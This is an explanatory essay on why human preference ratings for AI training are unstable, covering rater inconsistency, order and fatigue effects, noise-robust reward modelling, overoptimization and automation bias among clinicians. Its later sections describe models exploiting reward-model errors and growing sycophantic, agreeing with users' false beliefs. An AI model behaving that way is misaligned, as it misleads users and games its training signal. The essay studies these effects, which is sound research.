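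The researchers treat the 44 pairs as ratings from different occasions, but some pairs may have been rated at the same time. One person gave scores of 100 and 50 to the same reply, which accepted the user's thanks for investing tips. That reply fits only one point in one conversation, so the two copies were probably shown together as alternatives. A rater who sees two identical answers may feel obliged to score them differently, or may leave one slider untouched. Four of the nine published examples include a score of exactly 50, which is consistent with an untouched slider if the sliders started in the middle.

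Even ratings from different conversations were usually made close together in time, because the whole task took 70 minutes on average. The 44 pairs are good evidence that a single score can be unreliable, but not that raters score differently in the morning and evening.

### Four kinds of answer

Ghafouri and colleagues base their explanation on survey research. In 1964, Philip Converse found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related, which suggested that many had no settled opinion. The researchers apply this idea to ratings of AI and distinguish four types of response. The table gives their examples of each type and how many of the 44 cases they assigned to it.

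| Type | What the score reflects | Example | Cases | Proposed treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | No preference, only the need to answer | A greeting: 10, 50 and 100 | 25 | Exclude it or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | A view formed on the spot from whatever comes to mind | A neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
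| Measurement artefact | Confusion or inattention | A reply that merely repeated the user's message: 47 and 1 | 4 | Fix the task or screen the raters |
| Genuine preference | A real view, which may still be unsettled | A reply that agreed with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 | Use it for training |

These counts depend heavily on what the researchers thought people could plausibly care about. They could not imagine a stable preference about a greeting, so they classified unstable scores for greetings as non-attitudes, though some people may well prefer a shorter or warmer greeting. They put all 18 exchanges with generic content in that category. They present the strong link between content and category as support for their scheme, but they had used the content to decide the category. The researchers acknowledge that they can't observe what raters were thinking and that others might classify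 borderline cases differently.

A score could change because of an extraneous influence, a missing preference or a vague question. If an extraneous influence is responsible, the direction of the change should be predictable from the situation, such as the previous answer or the time of day. If the rater has no preference, the scores should vary randomly. If the question is vague, raters should become more consistent once they are told whether "good" means accurate, polite or useful.

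The 44 pairs don't show which of these explanations applies. PRISM deliberately gave participants no guidelines on what makes a good answer, so a vague question could explain many of the changes. Consistent scores wouldn't prove that the question was clear, either. As the researchers point out, someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable scores, even if the developer meant emotional support.

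### The same request in different words

In PluriHarms, no one saw the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues looked for requests with similar meanings. They found seven pairs and judged three to be equivalent. Across those three, 17 percent of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. In the most extreme case, one person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help with dangerously manipulating a nuclear reactor.

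The average rating was 80 for one reactor request and 65 for the other. Random errors would have roughly cancelled out, leaving the two averages close, so many raters seem to have reacted to the same difference in wording. The request rated more harshly mentioned ignoring alarms, while the other mentioned maximising power output and suppressing automatic shutdown. Some people may have taken the latter for a question about running a power plant, in which case the two requests differed in meaning as well as wording.

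Another pair of questions looks more like a case of individual instability. The two questions, both about finding weaknesses in an app, received average ratings of 48 and 49, yet 22 percent of raters scored them more than 30 points apart, some rating the first higher and others the second. Raters saw the two questions at different points in a list of 150, so the comparison can't separate the effect of wording from that of order or tiredness.

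The wording of the instructions also matters. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) cites a study in which paraphrasing the guidelines lowered agreement between annotators from a kappa of 0.81 to 0.72, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The annotators had confirmed that both versions described the same task. This supports the vague-question explanation, though the study measured agreement between people, not the stability of one person's answers.

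### Who counts as inconsistent

To calculate a score for each rater in PluriHarms, Ghafouri and colleagues first had three AI models sort the requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept only the labels on which all three agreed. For each theme in which a person had rated at least five requests, they then calculated:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the person's ratings within the theme / expected variance of the same number of that person's ratings chosen at random

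A ratio near 1 means that a person's ratings within a theme are no more alike than a random selection of their ratings. The researchers interpret a low ratio as a sign of stable preferences and a high one as a sign of weak or missing preferences. They averaged each person's ratios across themes and split the raters at the median. The half with lower ratios rated requests 13.2 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between a person's average ratio and average harm rating was −0.65.

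Despite its name, the ratio doesn't measure whether anyone changed their mind. Li and colleagues generated requests to cover the whole range from benign to harmful, and requests on the same theme can differ greatly in severity, so a careful rater should give them different scores.

The ratio can also make leniency look like instability. Suppose two people rate ten requests, five about weapons and five about office gossip, and would give the same ratings again tomorrow. The strict one gives 100 to all five weapons requests and the nastiest gossip request, and 0 to the rest. The lenient one gives 100 to the two worst weapons requests and 0 to the rest.

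The strict rater's ratio is 0 for weapons and 0.75 for gossip, an average of about 0.4. The lenient rater's is 1.7 for weapons and 0 for gossip, an average of about 0.8. The lenient rater therefore looks twice as inconsistent, although neither has wavered. A different mix of requests could reverse the result, so this example doesn't prove that this happened in PluriHarms, but it is another possible explanation for why the "inconsistent" raters were more permissive.

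Carelessness could also explain why inconsistency goes together with lower harm ratings. Someone who moves the slider at random will average about 50, and will therefore seem lenient about any request that others rate at 80. The researchers argue from this correlation that inconsistency is not symmetric noise, but on a scale with fixed ends, even random answers pull the average toward the middle.

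### What filtering changed

In their abstract, Ghafouri and colleagues write that filtering out highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 percent of requests and moved average ratings by over 13 points. Their appendix supports smaller figures. The 13.2 points are the gap between the average ratings of the two halves of the raters, so dropping one half would raise the overall average by only about 6.6 points.

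To reach a verdict on each request, they repeatedly drew five raters and called the request harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. The verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests (11.3 percent) when they drew only from the less inconsistent half of raters instead of from everyone, and for 11 (7.3 percent) when they drew only from the more inconsistent half. The two counts add up to 28, or 18.7 percent, so the headline figure seems to combine the results of two opposite filters.

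Some verdicts would probably change whichever raters the researchers removed, because the dataset contains so many borderline requests. Dropping a random half of the raters would show how many verdicts change in this way. Without that comparison, it is unclear how much of the 11.3 percent is due to inconsistency.

The filter may also exclude some kinds of people more than others. The researchers found that age, sex, education, politics and other traits explained little or none of the variation in inconsistency, so the filter probably wouldn't exclude one demographic group. But the correlation of −0.65 means that it would disproportionately exclude people who consider the requests less harmful. That removes noise if those people are careless, but if they hold a steady, lenient view, it removes their opinion from the data.

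Li and colleagues provide evidence that some differences between raters are stable. They gave an AI model one person's ratings of 100 requests and had it predict that person's ratings of the other 50. The predictions were off by about 20 points on average, compared with about 25 when the model saw the group's average ratings instead. If a person's answers were pure noise, seeing their own ratings would not have improved the predictions. People with more experience of online abuse tended to give higher harm ratings, and those who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower ones, but traits like these explained only about 2 percent of the variation.

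The filter therefore probably removes some of both. Separating the two would require asking the same people about the same requests again, since only the careless raters' answers would change. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the reward model.

### Labelling the same item twice

A few recent studies asked people to repeat their labels. In *Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (Du, 2025), five professional annotators chose the better of two AI responses, then labeled a tenth of the examples again after a week. Their self-agreement was 0.73. Du does not define this measure, but if it is the share of identical choices, the annotators reversed 27 percent of their preferences, compared with the 50 percent expected from random choices.

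Of two other groups of five, one used a five-point scale and had self-agreement of 0.76. The other used Du's own method, with separate sliders for support and opposition, and had self-agreement of 0.84. This doesn't show that the sliders made anyone more consistent, because each group contained different people and agreement on a scale is not comparable with agreement on a choice between two options.

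Du also reports that quality fell by 0.08 an hour with simple choices and by 0.03 with the sliders, but does not say how quality was measured or in what units. These figures are too poorly documented to support a conclusion, though they may attract attention because direct figures on fatigue during preference labelling are so rare.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) found much more consistent raters. They judged how similar two AI responses were, then rated some of the pairs again after a substantial delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original on a five-point scale. This is a lenient standard for consistency, but random ratings would meet it only about half the time.

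The same raters agreed much less with one another. Their agreement on overall similarity was 0.37 by Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The two results aren't on the same scale, but they suggest that most of the disagreement came from lasting differences between people. Raters may also find it easier to repeat a judgment of similarity than a judgment of which response is better.

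An expert's answers can be more stable on one part of a task than on another. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and gave each segment one of seven labels for its role in the story. When the expert repeated the task months later, the boundaries were mostly in the same places, but the labels had changed in every myth. The new sequence of labels was similar to the old one but began a step earlier or later. Overlapping categories could explain this shift more easily than tiredness could, though a study of one expert can't show how common such shifts are.

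### The order of items

Some annotators notice that earlier items affect their ratings. *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) describes an annotator, scoring texts for subjectivity, who felt more sensitive to objectivity after several highly subjective texts in a row and tended to give the next texts lower scores. This would be a contrast effect like the one in the German grant interviews, but it is one person's impression. Each annotator saw the texts in a different random order, so such an effect could also explain some of the disagreement between annotators.

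The same paper cites reports of sequence effects in three other labelling tasks. Mathur and colleagues found these effects in ratings of emotional intensity, Toker and colleagues in ratings of product reviews, and Beck and colleagues in labels for hate speech and offensive language. Beck and colleagues used data from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), an experiment in which annotators labelled the same tweets under five task designs.

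One design showed the options for hate speech, offensive language and neither on a single screen. Others asked about hate speech and offensive language separately and varied which question came first. In another, annotators checked all their tweets for hate speech and then went through them again for offensive language. Every design used the same tweets, so the tweets can't account for differences in the labels.

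Each annotator labelled at most 50 tweets, so an order effect could come from people getting used to the task or comparing neighbouring tweets, and it would be weak evidence about fatigue after a full day of labelling. These tasks also ask people to classify existing text, whereas a choice between two AI responses on the same screen may depend less on what came before. Nobody appears to have published a large test of order effects in preference labels.

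### Simulated fatigue and suspected distress

Some research on annotator fatigue uses simulated annotators instead of people. *Improving Annotator Selection in Active Learning* (Mortágua, 2025) tested software that chooses who should label each item. The simulated annotators' moods rose and fell over the day, and their performance worsened by an assumed 2 or 4 percent as fatigue increased. Software that took mood and fatigue into account produced fewer labelling errors than software that used only past accuracy.

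This result depends on the simulation's built-in assumption that fatigue causes errors. Mortágua based the simulated moods and fatigue on earlier research about human performance, so the assumption isn't arbitrary. The experiment can show whether better scheduling would help if fatigue had an effect of this size, but it can't show whether fatigue has such an effect.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk hypothesize that raters under sustained psychological strain come to prefer responses that immediately comfort and validate the user over responses that move on to advice. This effect would last longer than that of an afternoon's tiredness. The strain could come from the preference task itself, if it includes conversations about abuse or suicide. It could also carry over from content moderation, if the same workers do both jobs.

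Most of the evidence for such strain comes from content moderators, who often review violent material at high speed with little support. Public sources don't show how many of them also compare AI responses, or whether their preferences change. The paper's calculations use hypothetical numbers, such as strain shifting preferences by 15 percentage points in a fifth of the labels.

Only the first of the paper's five predictions is directly about raters. It is that the longer raters are exposed to distressing material, the more they will prefer validating responses. Testing this requires records that only developers and their suppliers hold. Even with those records, the paper notes, a correlation would not show that exposure caused the preference unless the study could separate exposure from changes in the tasks.

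The other four predictions concern finished models. One is that affected models should be unusually comforting when a user is lonely or in crisis, but not when someone asks a neutral factual question. Outsiders could test this, but a positive result would be hard to interpret, because a developer might have told raters to reward comfort in a crisis or trained the model to offer it without using raters. The first prediction is therefore the important one, and nobody has reported a test of it on production data.

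### The missing records

Each explanation for unstable ratings requires different records, as the table shows.

| Record | Question it would help to answer |
|---|---|
| A lasting anonymous code for each rater | Did the same people change, or did others take over? |
| The time of every label and break | Do ratings drift during a session and recover after rest? |
| The order of the items | Does the previous response affect the next rating? |
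| Planned repeats of some items | Would the rater give the same answer again? |
| The versions of the model and the instructions | Did the ratings change because the task changed? |

The codes matter even if nobody wants to study individual raters. Suppose half the raters approve 40 percent of responses, the other half approve 60 percent, and nobody changes their standards. The overall approval rate is 50 percent. If the strict half leave after a month, another case of selective dropout, the rate rises to 60 percent. Without the codes, the raters would seem to have become more lenient.

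PRISM and PluriHarms do include such codes, which made the reanalysis possible. But PluriHarms contains no repeated requests, and the identical answers in PRISM seem to be accidental. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, more widely used RLHF datasets lack the repeated items, variations in wording or information about timing that their tests require. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which examines disagreement between groups of annotators, had to exclude two of its four datasets from an analysis because the annotators' identities had been discarded.

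Researchers who know about these influences can't always account for them. *Who and What?* (2026), a study of why people disagree about offensive language, lists among its limitations that it ignores the order of items, differences between batches, and whether annotators give the same answer when they see an item again. Deliberately repeating some items would be an inexpensive first step. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating only a small subset, though they don't know how small it could be and still be useful.

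## What rater noise does to a trained reward model

Inconsistent ratings do not always spoil a reward model. The damage depends on whether the errors are random and, if they aren't, on what they go together with. The Bradley–Terry formula helps to work this out. In short form, the chance that a rater prefers response A to response B is σ(Δ), where Δ is A's score minus B's score and σ is the logistic function. Training works backwards from the labels to the scores. If a share *p* of the labels favours A, the gap that fits them is:

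Δ = ln(p / (1 − p))

An 80 percent preference, for example, gives a gap of 1.39. The calculations below assume that the reward model fits every preference exactly, so any error comes from the raters.

### Random flips

Suppose raters really prefer A with probability *p*, but record the opposite choice with probability ε, whatever the responses are. The share of labels that favour A is then:

(1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

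If *p* is 80 percent and ε is 10 percent, 74 percent of the labels favour A, and the learned gap shrinks from 1.39 to 1.05. A still gets the higher score, as it would at any flip rate below 50 percent. At 50 percent the labels contain no information, and above that the order reverses.

Inattention has the same effect. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) models a rater who considers some items carefully and tosses a coin for the rest. Half of the tosses match the answer the rater would have chosen with care, so a rater who tosses a coin on one item in five has a flip rate of 10 percent.

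Flips shrink large gaps the most, as the table shows.

| True preference for A | True gap | Learned gap, 10% flips | Learned gap, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 80% | 1.39 | 1.05 | 0.62 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 2.11 | 1.07 |

The reward model therefore still ranks the better answer higher, but underestimates how much better an excellent answer is than a terrible one. Developers also need more labels to detect a close preference, roughly 1.6 times as many if 10 percent of labels are flipped and four times as many if 25 percent are.

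### A pull toward the response shown first

Some raters may lean toward whichever response they see first. We can represent this bias as a constant *b* added to the gap, so that they choose the first response with probability σ(Δ + b). If the software randomises the positions, the bias helps A in about half the comparisons and hurts it in the rest. With a true preference for A of 80 percent and a *b* of 0.2, raters choose A 83 percent of the time when it comes first and 77 percent when it comes second. The average is just under 80 percent, and the learned gap is 1.37 instead of 1.39.

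If one model's answers always come first, the bias from presentation order doesn't cancel out. Two equally good responses then come out at 55 to 45 percent, and collecting more labels doesn't remove the gap. With 100 labels, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so a developer might attribute the lead to chance. With 10,000 labels, it is half a point, and the false lead looks certain. Canvas's alphabetical default has a similar effect when it places the same students last on every assignment.

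A reward model usually receives only the text of the responses, not their positions. It can reproduce the false lead only by rewarding features that distinguish the favoured model's answers, such as their length or usual opening phrases. A display setting could therefore lead the reward model to score a writing style more highly.

### Labels that share a session

Labels from one session may also resemble each other because the rater was in the same mood, or had just read the same instructions, throughout. Statisticians measure this resemblance with a correlation, ρ. For *n* labels in sessions of *m* labels each:

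effective sample size = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With 10,000 labels, sessions of 200 and a ρ of 0.02, the denominator is 4.98, so the labels carry about as much information as 2,000 independent ones. If raters choose the longer answer half the time overall, even a correlation this small means their underlying rate varies from session to session with a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points.

Longer sessions add little information. If the 50 sessions in this example were twice as long, the effective sample size would rise only from about 2,000 to 2,200. Running 100 sessions of the original length would require the same number of labels and raise it to about 4,000.

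The same formula applies to groups of raters who share working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate that 1,000 raters in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 within each group, would provide as much information as 48 independent raters. They chose these numbers as an illustration and note that nobody has measured the correlation among RLHF raters.

Correlation makes an estimate less precise without pushing it in a particular direction. The formula also describes a simple average, but a reward model learns from comparisons. If a rater in a strict mood marks down both responses equally, the choice between them may not change.

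### Errors that follow a feature

The most damaging errors favour a recognisable feature of the responses. Suppose two answers are equally good, but one is more readable. Rested raters split evenly between them, while tired raters choose the more readable one 65 percent of the time. If tired raters supply a fifth of the labels, 53 percent of all labels favour the more readable answer, which gives it an undeserved lead of 0.12 in log-odds.

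These errors create a difference where none existed, whereas random flips could only shrink a real one. Collecting more labels would only give a more precise estimate of the 53 percent, and randomising the positions would not help. Because readability varies across thousands of pairs, the reward model can learn a general preference for easier answers and apply it to responses that no tired rater saw. An easier answer would then score higher than one that is better by less than 0.12.

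### Experiments with added noise

To measure the effect of noise, researchers usually start with labels they treat as correct, corrupt some of them, and train on the result. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) describes the standard method as swapping the winner and loser in a randomly chosen share of the pairs. Experiments of this kind test random flips, which harm a reward model less than other labeling errors do.

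The results are fairly reassuring for such errors. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) replaced varying shares of the labels with random ones and tested the reward models on RewardBench, where guessing scores about 50 percent. The score was 80.4 percent with a quarter of the labels random, 75.7 percent with half and 53.2 percent with all of them. A random label is correct about half the time, so randomizing half the labels is equivalent to flipping roughly 25 percent of them.

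The same experiment included a systematic error that shifted the strength of raters' preferences by one level. This hardly affected the scores, probably because exaggerating a preference seldom changes which response the rater prefers. A consistent error is therefore harmful mainly when it favours one sort of response over another.

In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) tested how noise changes the value of extra data. They used a large reward model in place of human raters and trained smaller models on up to 300,000 of its comparisons. In the noisy version, they drew each label at random according to its Bradley–Terry probability, so mistakes were common in close pairs and rare in clear ones. This changed 33.6 percent of the labels.

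With or without the noise, the best achievable improvement in the responses grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each tenfold increase in data added slightly less than the one before. This curve explained about 95 percent of the variation with noise and 97 to 99 percent without it. The good fit doesn't show that the noise was harmless, because noise could lower the curve without changing its shape. Aouad and colleagues suggest that more comparisons may be needed before the noise averages out.

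The noise in the experiment also follows the Bradley–Terry formula, since each label was independent of the others and the chance of a mistake depended only on how close the two scores were. The experiment shows that a reward model can learn from data in which a third of the labels are wrong in this sense, but it doesn't test the effects of moods that raters share or of a taste for readable answers.

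Noise that varies from response to response can do much more harm. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used labels that mark a single response as good or bad, and made some more likely to flip than others based on a model's predictions. It then measured how much of the variation in the correct labels the trained reward models explained. Ordinary training gave an R² of −0.187 on a dataset called HelpSteer, which is worse than assigning every response the average score, but 0.383 and 0.652 on two other datasets. The main comparisons don't include a reward model trained on uncorrupted labels, so they don't show how much of the shortfall came from the noise.

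Human raters can disagree with the intended standard more often than they would by guessing at random. *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences* (2026) compares human labels for two simulated control tasks with the reward that defined success. The labels contradicted the reward in 55 percent of cases on one task and 60 percent on the other. Random guessing would contradict it about half the time, so a rate of 60 percent suggests that the raters were judging something else, such as whether a movement looked natural. If so, the labels accurately recorded a preference the researchers had not meant to measure.

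Noise may also be more harmful when training involves no reward model. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks each answer, for example against the known solution to a mathematics problem. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) reports measurable losses with 20 to 30 percent noise and no safe level of noise. One possible reason is that a wrong answer key produces the same error every time the model tries the problem, whereas a reward model can average over many labels for similar responses.

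### Methods that tolerate noise

Early remedies targeted pairs with weak preferences. *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II* (2024) reports that the 20 percent of pairs with the weakest preferences made the reward model noticeably worse on new data. Reversing suspicious labels helped, and so did *label smoothing*, which trains the model toward a target short of complete certainty. Later methods make more specific assumptions about where the errors are.

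The simplest assumption is that every label has the same known chance of being wrong. *Robust DPO* uses it to correct direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the corrected loss, the quantity that training tries to minimise:

corrected loss = [(1 − ε) × loss for the recorded label − ε × loss for the opposite label] / (1 − 2ε)

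This undoes the effect of the flips. In the earlier example, 74 percent of the labels favoured A, and (0.74 − 0.10) / 0.80 recovers the true 80 percent. But a developer who assumed that 20 percent of labels were flipped would get (0.74 − 0.20) / 0.60, or 90 percent, and a gap of 2.20 instead of 1.39. According to the guide, most real noise falls between 5 and 20 percent, which is a wide enough range for this mistake to matter.

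The correction also makes the readability error worse. If labels favour the easier answer 53 percent of the time, correcting for a flip rate of 10 percent raises that to about 54 percent, and the easier answer's undeserved lead grows from 0.12 to 0.15. This happens because the formula treats the tired raters' preference as a real one that flips have partly hidden.

Other methods look for individual bad labels. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes SelectiveRM, which assumes that a correct label usually agrees with the labels of similar responses. During training, it ignores a chosen fraction of the labels, those that fit this pattern worst. On corrupted HelpSteer data, SelectiveRM raised R² from 0.087 to 0.308, and language models trained with its scores did slightly better on three safety tests.

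Before testing the method, the researchers used existing software to look for suspect labels in five public datasets, and it flagged between 1.4 and 48 percent of the labels in each. These figures are poor estimates of the flip rate, because a dataset in which 48 percent of the labels were random flips would contain almost no information. The software probably also flagged many close calls, where either answer was reasonable.

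The researchers acknowledge that SelectiveRM may fail if the noise resembles a systematic pattern. For example, if most raters were tired and consistently chose the easier answer, the few rested raters who chose the more accurate one would look inconsistent, and the method might discard their labels.

CleanRM assumes that each response has its own error rate and that the developer has a small set of correct labels. It uses this set to estimate how likely each noisy label is to be wrong in either direction, then corrects each one separately. With the 5 percent of labels that the researchers had kept clean, it reached an R² of 0.343 on HelpSteer, compared with 0.100 for a version that assumed one error rate for all labels. The comparison favours CleanRM because the researchers had added exactly the kind of noise it assumes, but it shows that a single error rate can be a poor substitute for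 rates that differ between responses.

CleanRM also improved the language models trained afterwards. On HarmBench, one of three safety tests, a model trained with its scores got 0.794, compared with 0.665 for the same model trained with an ordinary reward model. These benefits depend on the clean labels being right. The researchers suggest getting them from expert audits or repeated annotation, but raters who share a taste for readable answers would agree on the same wrong labels.

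*PLC-DPO* (Cho, Ahn and Yun, 2026) treats each label as correct, reversed or a tie. It checks whether the language model, as trained so far, favours the recorded winner more than the original model did. It reinforces labels that fit this preference, reverses those that clearly contradict it, and avoids learning a strong preference from the rest.

The test was to swap 5 to 30 percent of the labels at random. At 30 percent, PLC-DPO's responses beat those of ordinary DPO trained on clean labels in 62 percent of comparisons on Vicuna, a set of about 80 prompts. The figure was 57 percent for a rival method, ROPO, and between 27 and 39 percent for four other noise-tolerant methods. With so few prompts, the 5-point difference between the top two could easily be chance. The ranking also depends on the test, since ROPO came last of the six methods when results were averaged over 57 combinations of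 dataset, model and benchmark.

Because PLC-DPO uses the model's own preferences to judge the labels, an early mistake can reinforce itself. If the model has already learned to favour readable answers, a careful rater's vote for a better answer that is harder to read will look like an error, and the method may reverse it. Cho and colleagues added safeguards, including a period of ordinary training at the start, but they still list errors shared by the model and its starting version as a limitation.

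### How optimisation enlarges an error

A small error in the scores can become a large one in the finished model, because training favours whatever scores highest. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this using a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgment. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised responses against the smaller models. The gold score rose at first and later fell, even though the smaller models' scores kept rising.

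In *best-of-n* sampling, a language model writes *n* responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score then followed this formula:

improvement = d × (α − βd)

Here *d* is the square root of a standard measure of how far the chosen responses have moved from the model's usual ones, and it grows with *n*. The constants α and β depend on the reward model. The improvement peaks when *d* reaches α / 2β, and when *d* is twice that, the chosen responses are no better than the usual ones.

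Independent noise in the scores cannot explain the fall under Gao and colleagues' basic assumptions. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, the share of an apparent gain that is real is:

variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise)

If the noise has a quarter of the variance of quality, 80 percent of any gain in score is a gain in quality. The responses are worse than their scores indicate, but choosing responses with higher scores still improves quality. The labels in the main experiments also contained no rater noise, because the gold model always chose the response it scored higher. Reward models can therefore have exploitable errors even when every label follows the intended standard.

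One early remedy for overoptimization is to combine the scores of several reward models. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) reports that this still helped with 25 and 35 percent label noise. It works best when the models make different mistakes, but models that all learn from labels favouring readable answers will probably share that preference.

For errors that follow a feature, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk calculate how much optimisation adds. Developers usually penalise a language model for moving away from its original behaviour, with a strength λ. In the ideal case, an undeserved lead multiplies the odds of the favoured response by:

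e^(lead / λ)

Suppose the original model is equally likely to give either of two equally good answers, and the reward model scores the more readable one 0.12 higher. When λ is 1, the trained model gives the readable answer 53 percent of the time, the same share as in the labels. That share rises to 77 percent when λ is 0.1 and 92 percent when λ is 0.05. A smaller λ amplifies real differences in quality in the same way, so the error matters most when the answers are otherwise close.

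The best evidence that this happens concerns *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* that optimisation increases sycophancy when agreeing responses are sufficiently overrepresented among high-scoring ones. If the optimisation is weak, it is enough that agreeing responses score higher on average than correcting ones. The increase can occur only if the model sometimes agrees with the user's mistake before optimisation.

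Raters can prefer agreement in most pairs without creating such a gap, because the scores also reflect how strong the preferences are. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing response 60 percent of the time in nine pairs, and the correcting response 99 percent of the time in a tenth. Each of the nine mild preferences adds 0.41 to the total gap and the strong one subtracts 4.60, so the average gap is about −0.09, slightly in favour of correcting the user.

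Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each prompt, they compared the scores of 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. The agreeing responses scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts. As *n* grew, best-of-n sampling made the chosen responses more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest.

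This supports the theory that the scores determine the direction of the change, but it does not establish why those reward models favoured agreement. The researchers did not trace the scores back to individual raters or their working conditions. Earlier research they cite found that people tend to prefer responses that match the user's views, so the labels are a plausible source of the reward models' preference. A stable preference for agreement among raters would be enough to explain it, even without fatigue.

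They also derive a correction that subtracts a penalty from the score whenever a response agrees with a false belief. The penalty is just large enough to stop optimisation from increasing sycophancy, and it otherwise changes the trained model as little as possible. The correction requires a reliable way to detect such agreement. A similar penalty for readability would require developers to know that tired raters favoured readable responses, and by how much.

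## People who review and audit AI output

Preference raters usually compare two responses, while someone who approves or audits an AI system's work usually sees one answer and has to accept, change or reject it. *Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Following an accurate system is often sensible, but it defeats the purpose when the reviewer's job is to catch the system's mistakes.

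### Radiologists given wrong suggestions

Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious an image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested rating for each image and believed it came from a new AI product, which did not exist. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave them a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

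| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The gaps are large, but they combine the help from correct suggestions with the harm from wrong ones. If inexperienced radiologists would get 60 percent right on their own, correct suggestions add about 20 points and wrong ones take away about 40. If they would get only 40 percent right, correct suggestions add about 40 points and wrong ones take away about 20. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that the suggestions were wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. The experiment shows that wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists, but not how often this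 happens in a clinic.

Other experiments compared the same people with and without AI. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, which are bulges in blood vessels, in 20 brain scans. When the AI marked something harmless as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers rated 23 percent of scans as unremarkable, down from 63 percent without AI. The share fell from 60 to 47 percent among moderately experienced readers and stayed at 63 percent among very experienced ones. This is weak evidence that experts are unaffected, because each group did only 30 of these readings with AI and 30 without. The very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment also did much worse when the AI's suggestions were wrong.

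A system can also mislead people by failing to flag a problem. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers examined 60 cases with and without AI. For cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71 percent without AI and 39 percent with it. This was another small study with an unusually high share of AI errors.

Measuring automation bias requires an estimate of how people would have answered without the AI. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with doctors training in breast imaging, counts a response as automation bias if it matches the AI's wrong suggestion. But some doctors might have made the same mistake anyway. If 50% of all answers match the wrong suggestion, and 20% would have matched without it, the suggestion accounts for only 30 of the 50 percentage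 points.

Part of the effect may depend little on whether the advice comes from a machine. Sánchez cites an experiment in which some physicians were told that wrong advice came from an AI system, and others were told that the same advice came from a human expert. The advice reduced both groups' accuracy by about the same amount.

People also make the opposite mistake and ignore good advice. In a randomised trial with 50 physicians, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 percent on difficult written cases, compared with 74 percent for those who couldn't. The model alone scored 92 percent. The trial didn't establish why the physicians gained so little, but they may have dismissed correct suggestions.

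Reviewers can still do better overall with AI. In a Swedish trial with 105,934 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual two readers, and cut the reading workload by 44 percent. Some readers in the trial may have followed wrong suggestions, but the benefits outweighed any resulting losses in detection.

### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These overseers must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of the tendency to rely on it too much, which the Act calls automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must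 generally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due in August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 for uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as screening job applicants, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover.

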